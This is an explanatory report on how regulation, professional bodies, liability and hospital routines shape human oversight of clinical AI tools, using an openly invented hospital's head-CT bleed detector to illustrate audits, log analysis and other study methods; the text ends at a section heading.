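# How professional bodies, liability rules and hospital routines shape the oversight of clinical AI

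## What oversees a clinical AI tool

A clinical AI tool is machine-learning software whose output is used in patient care. Hospitals use such tools to sort scans, warn that a patient is getting worse, write notes and answer clinicians' questions. All of these tools are sometimes wrong, and oversight means noticing the errors and acting on them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and its output, and intervene when they see a risk. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also warn against making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the means to do so.

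In the United States, a federal regulator reviews some clinical AI tools before they go on sale. Much of the oversight after that depends on the professional bodies that set expectations for clinicians, the law that decides who pays when a patient is harmed, and the routines of the wards and reading rooms where clinicians use the tools.

### Kinds of tool, and how many physicians use them

Image-flagging tools analyse scans and mark cases with a suspected problem. CuraRad-ICH, for example, checks CT scans taken without contrast dye for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. It gives a single finding for the whole case, which the hospital's systems can use to move the scan up the radiologist's queue. According to the product description reproduced by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, nobody should base a clinical decision on the output alone or take it as proof that there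 is no bleed.

Deterioration scores use measurements that staff and monitors have already taken. A typical one checks hourly blood-oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of decline and alerts a nurse or doctor. Note-writing software drafts text, such as a visit note based on a recording of the consultation, for the physician to correct and sign. Question-answering systems respond to clinicians' queries with summaries of medical research. OpenEvidence, a well-known example, can draw on the full text of the JAMA Network's journals under an agreement with the network.

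If a triage tool misses a bleed, the scan stays in the ordinary queue with nothing to mark the mistake, whereas a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note is visible to the physician who has to sign it.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81 percent use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. The full results, in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), show that this 81 percent combines 72 percent who picked at least one use from a list of 17 and 9 percent who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so the fairer comparison is between 38 and 72 percent, slightly less than double. The unsure 9 percent also matter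 for oversight, because physicians can hardly check a tool if they don't know whether it is being used on their patients.

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
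| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Reading and writing are the most common uses, and help with diagnosis is the least common of the seven. The 1,342 physicians who answered the question reported their own use, so they may have undercounted tools that work in the background. An emergency physician, for example, might not report software that reorders a radiologist's queue. The results are also hard to reconcile with OpenEvidence's estimate, cited in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), that 40 percent of US doctors use its product every day. In the AMA's survey, only 39 percent used any AI tool for research summaries, at any frequency. The company's estimate is probably too high, or else many doctors look things up without thinking of it as using AI in their practice.

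### What the device regulator checks, and where its remit ends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act, excluding software for hospital administration, general healthy living, patient records, and storing or displaying data, along with some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains how the agency interprets that last exclusion. Such guidance is not binding, but the agency uses it to tell makers where it intends to enforce the law.

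Decision-support software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It works on medical information of the ordinary sort, such as symptoms, single test results and practice guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
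4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that flags bleeds on CT scans is a device because it analyses an image. A deterioration alert that runs on hourly readings is also a device, because those readings form a pattern and because the decision is urgent. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency gives weight to urgency because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no prompt came, and both happen more when there is no time to consider anything else. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore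 avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts that risk over the next 24 hours.

Note-writing software is harder to classify. The FDA gives the example of a program that drafts a report summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, from a radiologist's written findings. Strictly, this program fails the third condition. But under a policy it calls enforcement discretion, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. If the program also analyses the image, the rules apply in full. Other documentation tools still raise open questions, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. A system that matches a patient's details to published studies can fall outside the device definition,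 provided the clinician can see the basis for the answer and has time to review it.

In one morning, a radiologist might use a CT-flagging tool that the FDA reviewed, a report-drafting program that it has chosen not to regulate, and a literature tool outside its authority. The screen may not show which is which. The fourth condition is also weaker than it first looks, because it depends on what the maker intends and the information the maker supplies. A product can meet it even if no clinician ever reads that information.

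The FDA reviews AI tools that are medical devices before they are sold. It describes this as a focused review of overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies covered a suitably diverse set of patients for the intended use (quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is similar to one already on the market. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, put the total above 1,600 in September. MedTech Dive reported that the agency authorised a record 331 in 2025 and that most AI devices are in radiology. The public list is of limited help to a hospital looking up its own tool because, as the FDA cautions, it is not comprehensive and the published summaries omit most of what an applicant may have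 submitted.

The FDA has less evidence to judge a tool by once it is in use. In September 2025 it asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, including how people and software interact, but stressed that it was announcing no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). On 18 August 2026 it went further with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The paper suggests a test before sale, loosely modelled on the training of physicians, that starts with benchmark questions and then confirms the results in clinical use. It also suggests several ways to monitor devices after sale. Risk would depend on how strongly a tool steers its user towards an action (or takes the action itself) and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to Covington's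 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

None of this is yet policy. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and consists largely of 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, and the advice conflicts. Provider groups want developers held responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Bettelheim (2026) reported in November, in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. The agency lists AI among its guidance priorities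 for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a complete new framework for AI devices would not cover AI software that is not a device.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the argument of W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that oversight relies too heavily on the individual clinician. National rules assume that a clinician will review each recommendation. Hospitals are supposed to test tools on their own patients, but smaller and poorer hospitals lack the staff and rely on their clinicians instead. In both cases, the task of catching a flawed output falls to a doctor who often has neither the time nor the expertise to do it. The AMA's survey gives some support to the point about expertise. In that survey, 27 percent of physicians had received no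 AI training from any source, and only 11 percent of the rest said they had received a lot.

Price would give clinicians narrow, well-defined checking duties for now. In the longer run, he would have regulators test tools on the assumption that hardly anyone checks them, and have experts audit random samples afterwards. Gaube and colleagues trust human checking more, provided the hospital explicitly assigns and supports it, but they concede that it is not yet clear what makes it work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The disagreement is partly about how often clinicians catch errors and what makes them better at it.

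### Three forces on the clinician

A professional body is an organisation that sets or enforces expectations of clinicians. Examples include the AMA, state licensing boards, and specialty colleges, which publish standards for fields such as radiology. A board can end a career by suspending a licence, while an association mostly has to persuade. Few radiologists ever face a board, and professional standards influence most of them through their knowledge of what a competent colleague would do with the same scan and the same AI flag.

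Liability works by making harm expensive. An injured patient may sue the clinician, the hospital or the maker of the tool, and the legal tests differ for careless conduct and for a defective product. The prospect of a claim can change behaviour well before anyone files one, through what insurers ask and what hospital lawyers advise. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average, and 31 percent put them first.

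Hospital routines are less visible than professional bodies or liability rules. A routine is a repeated pattern of work shared by several people, and it determines who sees a tool's output and when. This timing can change the tool's effect even when the software and the law stay the same. If a radiologist sees the tool's flag before opening the scan, it will probably influence what she looks for. If the flag appears only after she has recorded her own reading, it serves as a second opinion.

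In their 2003 article *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, the organisation scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished two aspects of a routine, which researchers had tended to treat as a fixed programme and a source of stability, sometimes of inertia. The *ostensive* aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they say "this is how we read a head CT". The *performative* aspect is what particular people do on a particular occasion. Staff use the general pattern to guide and justify their actions, and their actions maintain the pattern or gradually change it. For example, a shortcut that works on one busy night can become how the department does things.

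Feldman and Pentland class a written policy as an artefact, which may match neither what staff believe the routine to be nor what they do. An examiner who reads the policy and interviews the head of department has therefore learned about the document and one person's idea of the routine. To learn what staff do, she has to watch them carry out the routine or find records that their work leaves behind.

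### The example hospital

Eastbrook General is an invented American community hospital with a 24-hour emergency department. Its own radiologists read scans during the day, and a contracted service reads them remotely overnight. The hospital has bought a tool, similar in purpose to CuraRad-ICH, that analyses every head CT taken without contrast. When the tool detects a suspected bleed, it moves the case to the top of the radiologist's worklist and adds a red marker, which emergency physicians can also see on their own screens. Other scans stay in order of arrival.

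Eastbrook's policy requires a radiologist to read every scan in full, flagged or not, and forbids anyone from treating a missing marker as a normal result. Gaube and colleagues use a head-CT tool as a worked example, and Eastbrook has the overseers they describe. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a change in the tool's accuracy over time). Their example also lists the time people have to review outputs and the channels between front-line and senior staff, but Eastbrook's policy covers neither.

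The night shift is where the arrangement is most exposed. At three in the morning an emergency physician has a patient with a headache who wants to go home, a scan with no marker, and a remote radiologist's report that has not arrived. The policy is clear about what should happen. Whether it does happen is another matter, and someone examining Eastbrook would need to ask, in this order:

1. What did the FDA authorise the tool to do, and does the hospital use it for anything else?
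2. How often is the tool right on Eastbrook's own patients and scanners, and what would a check of its accuracy leave unknown?
3. What do professional bodies require of the radiologist, the emergency physician and the hospital, and what follows if one of them ignores it?
4. If a missed bleed injures a patient, who is liable?
5. How would a jury or judge regard a radiologist who disagreed with the tool, or one who went along with it?
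6. Who approved the purchase, which losses did the contract shift between hospital and vendor, and does the hospital's insurance cover the rest?
7. Who sees the marker, at what point, and what do they do when it conflicts with their own reading, at night as well as by day?
8. When the tool or a reader makes an error, who records it, who investigates, and who has the authority to switch the tool off?
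9. What has changed since the tool arrived, in the policy, the contract or the habits of the staff, and did anyone decide on the change?

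## What a performance audit leaves open, and the methods that answer it

A performance audit checks how often a tool's outputs are right, on recorded or live cases. Eastbrook should start with one, because nobody can judge how its staff handle the bleed marker without knowing how often the marker is wrong. But an audit covers only the tool's outputs, so an examiner needs other methods to learn whether a radiologist opened the scan promptly, believed the marker or would have found the bleed anyway.

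### Setting up the audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that a hospital can follow without access to a tool's code. The procedure adapts a general framework for auditing AI by Raji and colleagues, and has five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection.

During scoping, the auditors write down what the tool is for, what the hospital hopes to gain and which outcomes must never happen. They map the path of a case through the tool and the department, list what could go wrong, and score each risk. In an example audit of a hip-fracture detector, severity ran from 1 (minor) to 4 (possible injury or death) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Auditors use the combined score, called the risk priority number, to rank the risks and decide what to test first. Liu and colleagues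 warn against treating this number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. During artefact collection, the auditors gather the data, the model's version history and any earlier evaluations. After testing, they decide whether the hospital should keep the tool, restrict it or withdraw it.

Newer frameworks extend this procedure to the people who use the tool or act on monitoring results. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* links monitoring results to named decision-makers through escalation paths agreed beforehand. *MDEF-AI* has evaluators record the clinical setting, profile the tool as clinicians encounter it, and then measure automation bias and other effects of clinicians' interaction with it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of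 how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

The test cases should resemble the hospital's ordinary work. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used a random sample of adult head CTs that 44 UK hospitals had sent for urgent remote reading. Random sampling preserves the usual mix of patients, but it yields few bleeds. A random 1,000 scans at Eastbrook would contain about 30 bleeds. If the tool flagged 27 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90 percent, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 74 and 97 percent. Using all 300 or so bleeds from a full year would narrow that range to between 86 and 93 percent at the same measured sensitivity. Eastbrook would do better to test the tool on every known bleed from the year plus a random sample of the other scans, weighting the results to match the real mix.

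Someone also has to decide which scans really show a bleed. At Eastbrook, the radiologist saw the tool's red marker before writing the report, so the tool may have influenced the report that auditors use to grade it. Two radiologists who cannot see the marker should read the test scans independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

A model's measured performance can depend heavily on the standard it is tested against. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters against three accepted definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.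 The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

### One year of head CTs at Eastbrook

Suppose Eastbrook scans 10,000 heads a year and 300 of the scans show a bleed. The tool flags 90 percent of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of the other scans unmarked (its specificity). These figures are invented but realistic. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies in real clinical conditions with sensitivities from 92 to 98.1 percent and specificities from 89.7 to 96 percent.

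| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 755 flags, 270 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 36 percent. The negative predictive value is 99.7 percent, largely because 97 percent of the scans had no bleed. The tool catches nine bleeds in ten, but a radiologist who sees only the flags will find most of them wrong.

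Predictive values depend on how common the condition is. At a hospital where 1 percent of head CTs show a bleed, only 15 percent of the same tool's flags would be correct, so a vendor's figure from a busy trauma centre is of little use elsewhere. False flags also lengthened the median reading by 1 minute 14 seconds in one study in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. For 485 false flags, that would add roughly ten hours a year, which is tolerable, though the extra work falls on people who may be reading alone at night.

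The 30 missed bleeds are the hardest part of the table to fill in. They are scattered among 9,245 unflagged scans, so rereading 1,000 of them would uncover about three. Auditors can find more by searching all the reports for mentions of haemorrhage and checking which patients came back within a month.

Calibration applies to tools that give a probability. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent have the condition. Users can easily mistake an ordinary score for a probability. The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested gives scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. Calibration can worsen while the AUC stays the same. Davis and colleagues found this with models that predict kidney injury, according to *Toward universal representations of the living*. Eastbrook's marker is either on or off, so its auditors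 would have to ask the vendor for the underlying score.

Overall figures can hide groups of patients for whom a tool works badly. The hip-fracture detector had an error rate of 2.5 percent overall but 50 percent in patients with abnormal bones or joints. Liu and colleagues also describe a model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the drain, which is a treatment for the condition, so it performed worse in undiagnosed patients.

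Eastbrook should check results separately for each scanner, for night scans and for patients who have had brain surgery. Small groups give unreliable figures, and Liu and colleagues treat a poor result in one of them as a reason to run a larger test. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* goes further and recommends setting a minimum standard for each group in advance and not using the tool in any group where it falls short. Only one of the studies it reviewed reported results by subgroup in the way it recommends, and none had set such a minimum.

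Accuracy can also drift, for example after a new scanner arrives. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's accuracy every week for almost six months and found no drift. Eastbrook sees only about six bleeds a week, too few for a weekly accuracy figure, but it can count flags. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a technique from manufacturing in which staff set limits for normal variation and investigate anything outside them. With an average of 14 or 15 flags a week, conventional limits would be roughly 3 and 26. Tracking flags this way would reveal a broken connection or a surge in false flags, but not a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent, which would remove less than one flag a week.

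Another option is to check the tool case by case. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues describe a system that estimates how far to trust each output of a commercial bleed detector without access to the detector's internal workings. They tested it on 2,919 scans. They also say that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored once it is in use. Even a group that builds its own tools can be slow to start monitoring. *State of the AI* describes a team that was set up in 2019 to develop and deploy algorithms but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024.

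Monitoring also needs a rule for what to do when performance falls. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on hard stop thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance below which the hospital immediately takes the tool out of use. Gaube and colleagues class this sort of monitoring as systemic oversight, which uses aggregate data to prevent future harm. It comes too late to help patients whose bleeds the tool has already failed to flag.

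### From a correct flag to a response

Now suppose that Eastbrook's radiologists open 80 percent of the correctly flagged scans in time, and accept the flag in 85 percent of those. The number of bleeds with a flag that someone acted on is

300 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 184,

or 61 percent of all the bleeds. The tool missed 30, radiologists opened another 54 flagged scans too late, and they rejected the flag on about 32 more. The audit measures only the 0.90.

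The hospital could therefore gain more by getting scans opened in time than by improving the tool. Raising the share of scans opened in time from 80 to 90 percent would add about 23 bleeds to the 184 without any change to the software, while raising the tool's sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent would add about 10.

The calculation has limits. Radiologists may still have found the other 116 bleeds, because Eastbrook's policy requires a full reading of every scan. The tool may not have helped with all 184, since a radiologist might have found many of them just as quickly without it. The 32 rejected flags may matter more than their number suggests if they include the faintest bleeds, where a second opinion is most useful. And an overall figure of 80 percent could result from 95 percent by day and 50 percent at night.

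### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why hospitals should run their own audits and how much an audit can leave out. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019.

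Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent), despite generating alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalisations. Only about 12 percent of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. To assess what the model added to ordinary care, the researchers counted the patients with sepsis whom it identified and who had not received timely antibiotics. There were 183, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

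Part of the gap came from the reference standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he said its analysis was not wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion instead of the illness.

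Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it was better at every site. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the flagged encounters were true cases. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

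The 60 percent figure leaves out some sepsis cases. The new version is unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there.

A model's measured performance also depends on whether an audit counts patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations both ways. When they took each patient's highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts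 for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. These results are for the version without local tuning. The drop was smaller at the four systems with tuned models, where the AUC for individual predictions was between 0.75 and 0.86 over a four-hour horizon.

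In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study's bad result, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model and that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Wong and colleagues. Their study was not designed to measure the alerts' effect on deaths, so even this much larger validation does not show whether patients did better because of them.

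### Testing the tool together with the work

Before a tool goes live, a hospital can run it in a silent trial, in which the software processes real patients' data but nobody treating them sees the output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that this tests whether the data arrive on time and how many alerts there would be. Only a study that shows clinicians the output can reveal whether it changes their behaviour. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* that most silent trials report accuracy figures, but far fewer check the outputs against what happened to the patients at the site.

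Accurate software can still fail in use. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists on recorded images, but in clinics in Thailand it rejected images or timed out because of poor lighting and slow internet connections. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* uses the case to argue that trials should examine these practical obstacles.

A large Swedish trial tested AI software and a new way of assigning radiologists together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the Swedish programme's standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them find suspicious areas.

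Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher, and it did, because the upper limit is below 1.20. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12 percent reduction reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* has a confidence interval that includes an 18 percent increase.

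Earlier results had shown 44 percent less reading work for radiologists and 29 percent more cancers detected, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, this is much better evidence than the Epic validations, because the results reflect what radiologists did with the output. For the same reason, they apply to the software and the reading procedure together. A clinic that buys the software but has one radiologist read every mammogram, or changes the rule for a second reading, is using an arrangement the trial did not test.

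Few tools have evidence of this quality. Researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). A community hospital cannot run a trial of 100,000 patients, but it can study its own staff and records.

### Methods for the remaining questions

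Research on clinicians and AI has focused on short-term measures such as diagnostic accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 86 of which compared people working with and without AI. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 mainly asked participants how much they trusted the tool. Stated trust may not match how clinicians behave on a night shift, so an examiner needs evidence of both.

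**Log analysis.** Record systems and image viewers log who opened what and when, which can show how long a flagged scan waited. The main design decision is what to count. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, a plan for studying overdose alerts, treats whether an alert reached its intended user, whether the user acted on it, and whether it was appropriate as separate questions. Eastbrook can review every flag instead of a sample, because a year produces only 755. With 270 correct flags, the hospital can estimate the share of these opened in time to within about 5 percentage points. If a third of the correct flags come at night, the margin for nights is about 8 points.

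Logs record clicks, which are easy to overinterpret. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users overrode 59.6 percent of 1,243 blood-pressure alerts, but the most common reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement. Averages can also hide differences between specialties. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, emergency clinicians accepted 96 percent of the painkiller alerts, while those in family and internal medicine accepted 48 percent. Logs can also omit the event that matters most. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports that when an alert led a doctor to change a prescription, the system did not keep the original order, so the researchers could not document the error that the alert had prevented. At Eastbrook, an emergency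 physician can glance at the red marker without leaving a record.

**Document analysis.** The policy, the vendor's instructions, the contract, training slides and committee minutes show what the hospital has told people to do and whom it has made responsible. An examiner should collect every dated version, since an unannounced change in wording can explain a change in behaviour. There will probably be a few dozen documents, few enough to read in full. Two people should code them separately using the same written definitions and then compare results. Documents cannot establish whether anyone follows them, and minutes tend to leave out the argument that preceded a decision.

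**Interviews** are the best way to learn why people act as they do. Around twenty would be reasonable for Eastbrook, spread across day and night radiologists, emergency physicians, CT technologists and managers, with more if the last few still produce new points. The sample must include the remote radiologists, though they are the hardest to reach. Questions about a specific recent case work better than "what do you usually do?", which people tend to answer by reciting the policy. Even so, people remember dramatic cases more easily, and staff may hesitate to admit shortcuts to someone their employer has sent.

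**Ethnography.** An observer who spends long periods with staff can see things that nobody thinks to mention, such as a phone call that gets a scan read before the worklist has updated. The observer has to choose between following a person through a shift and following a scan from the scanner to the report. Rare events are hard to study this way. Eastbrook has about two flags a day, so twenty eight-hour night shifts would include about 14 flags if they were evenly spread, and perhaps five real bleeds. That is enough to understand the routine but far too few to calculate a rate. People may also be more careful while someone is watching. This usually fades over weeks, but an observer who stays that long can start to share the staff's view of what is normal.

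**Vignette experiments.** Only an experiment can isolate the effect of one detail. Researchers write versions of a case that differ only in that detail, such as whether the tool flagged the scan, and randomly assign each person a version. If 40 percent of participants choose an action in one version and 50 percent in another, detecting the difference takes nearly 400 people per version. Eastbrook does not employ that many radiologists, so it would have to recruit through a professional society or have each reader judge many cases. Strong and colleagues found that 42 of the 67 comparative studies of diagnosis had the same clinicians read cases with and without AI, or used several readers. These experiments are less realistic than clinical work because participants have no patients waiting and nothing to lose by being wrong. Researchers use the same design with mock jurors to study blame.

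**Court cases and claims.** Judgments show how courts reason about responsibility, and insurers' closed claims show what the insurers paid to settle. The examiner must choose which jurisdictions and years to cover, and whether to include older cases about ordinary software, which may be necessary because there are so few about AI. The available records show almost nothing about how often errors happen, because many injured patients never sue and many settlements are confidential. Judgments are also out of date by the time they appear, since a case can take years to decide.

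**Incident reports.** Staff reports of errors and near misses can reveal a type of failure that no one had thought to test for. Eastbrook should review all reports about head CTs over at least two years, whether or not they mention the tool, because a missed bleed may look like an ordinary reading error. A language model can help sort large collections of reports into categories. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed categories by hand, used a language model to classify 6,514 Reddit posts, and manually checked 150 of its answers. Report counts are a poor guide to safety because a rise may mean more errors or just more willingness to report them. Public incident databases have further gaps.

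### A study plan for Eastbrook

The order of work matters because each step helps target the next. Documents set out what should happen, and the logs then show on which shifts it does not. Observation and interviews will be most useful for those shifts.

| Step | Material | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy, contract, training material, minutes | Every version since purchase | Find out who should do what, and how fast |
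| 2 | Scans read without sight of the marker | All known bleeds from one year, plus 1,000 random others | Measure accuracy, including by scanner and shift |
| 3 | Worklist and viewer logs | All 755 flags, split by day and night | Measure delay and agreement with the tool |
| 4 | Incident reports and returning patients | All head-CT cases over two years | See whether anyone recorded the missed bleeds |
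| 5 | Observation | 20 shifts, mostly at night | Find workarounds, and see how physicians treat unmarked scans |
| 6 | Interviews | About 20 people | Learn the reasons for what the logs and observation show |

The hospital's lawyers can review court cases and claims in parallel. A vignette experiment is worth the expense only if the first six steps leave a question about cause unanswered, such as whether a missing marker makes emergency physicians more willing to send a patient home. Eastbrook would probably need to run it with other hospitals.

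Before the interviews and observation begin, the hospital should promise staff that it will not use their interviews or the observer's notes to discipline them. Its lawyers should also find out whether a patient's lawyer could obtain those notes. Audit logs can already serve as evidence in malpractice cases, as *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* points out.

Logs and interviews will sometimes conflict. For example, the night radiologists may say that they open flagged scans immediately, while the log shows a median wait of 25 minutes. The examiner should first check the log for errors. The remote service may copy scans to its own system and read them there, so that the hospital's viewer records only a later visit. The two systems' clocks may also differ. If the timestamps are sound, the examiner should ask radiologists about ten or so specific scans they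 read, some opened quickly and some slowly, preferably within a few days of the reading. One may explain that the marker appeared late, another that she was on the phone about a stroke. An observer can then watch for the same causes on later shifts.

If the delay is real, the log is better evidence than the interviews of how long patients waited. The interviews still show what radiologists believe the routine to be. Since they already know they should open flagged scans at once, a reminder or more training is unlikely to help, and the hospital should look at staffing or the design of the worklist.

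The opposite conflict is harder to resolve. The log may show that radiologists open flagged scans quickly and agree with most of the correct flags, while the radiologists say they ignore the marker. Both can be true, because a competent reader will agree with a correct flag without relying on it, and the software moves flagged scans up the list even if nobody looks at the marker. More log data of the same kind will not show whether the radiologists rely on the marker. Eastbrook could hide the marker on a random half of flagged scans for a few months, without changing their place in the queue, and compare the readings. If that seems too risky with live patients, its radiologists could read a set of old scans twice, several weeks apart, once with the marker and once without.

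## Finding out what professional bodies require, and what gives it force

Eastbrook's logs might show that some emergency physicians send patients home before a radiologist has reported the scan. An examiner needs a standard to decide whether those physicians have failed in a duty. Professional bodies have published several such standards for clinicians who use AI. Some are precise enough to check against a hospital's records, while others are closer to statements of values. A clinician who ignores one may lose their licence or face no consequences.

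### What the texts ask of clinicians

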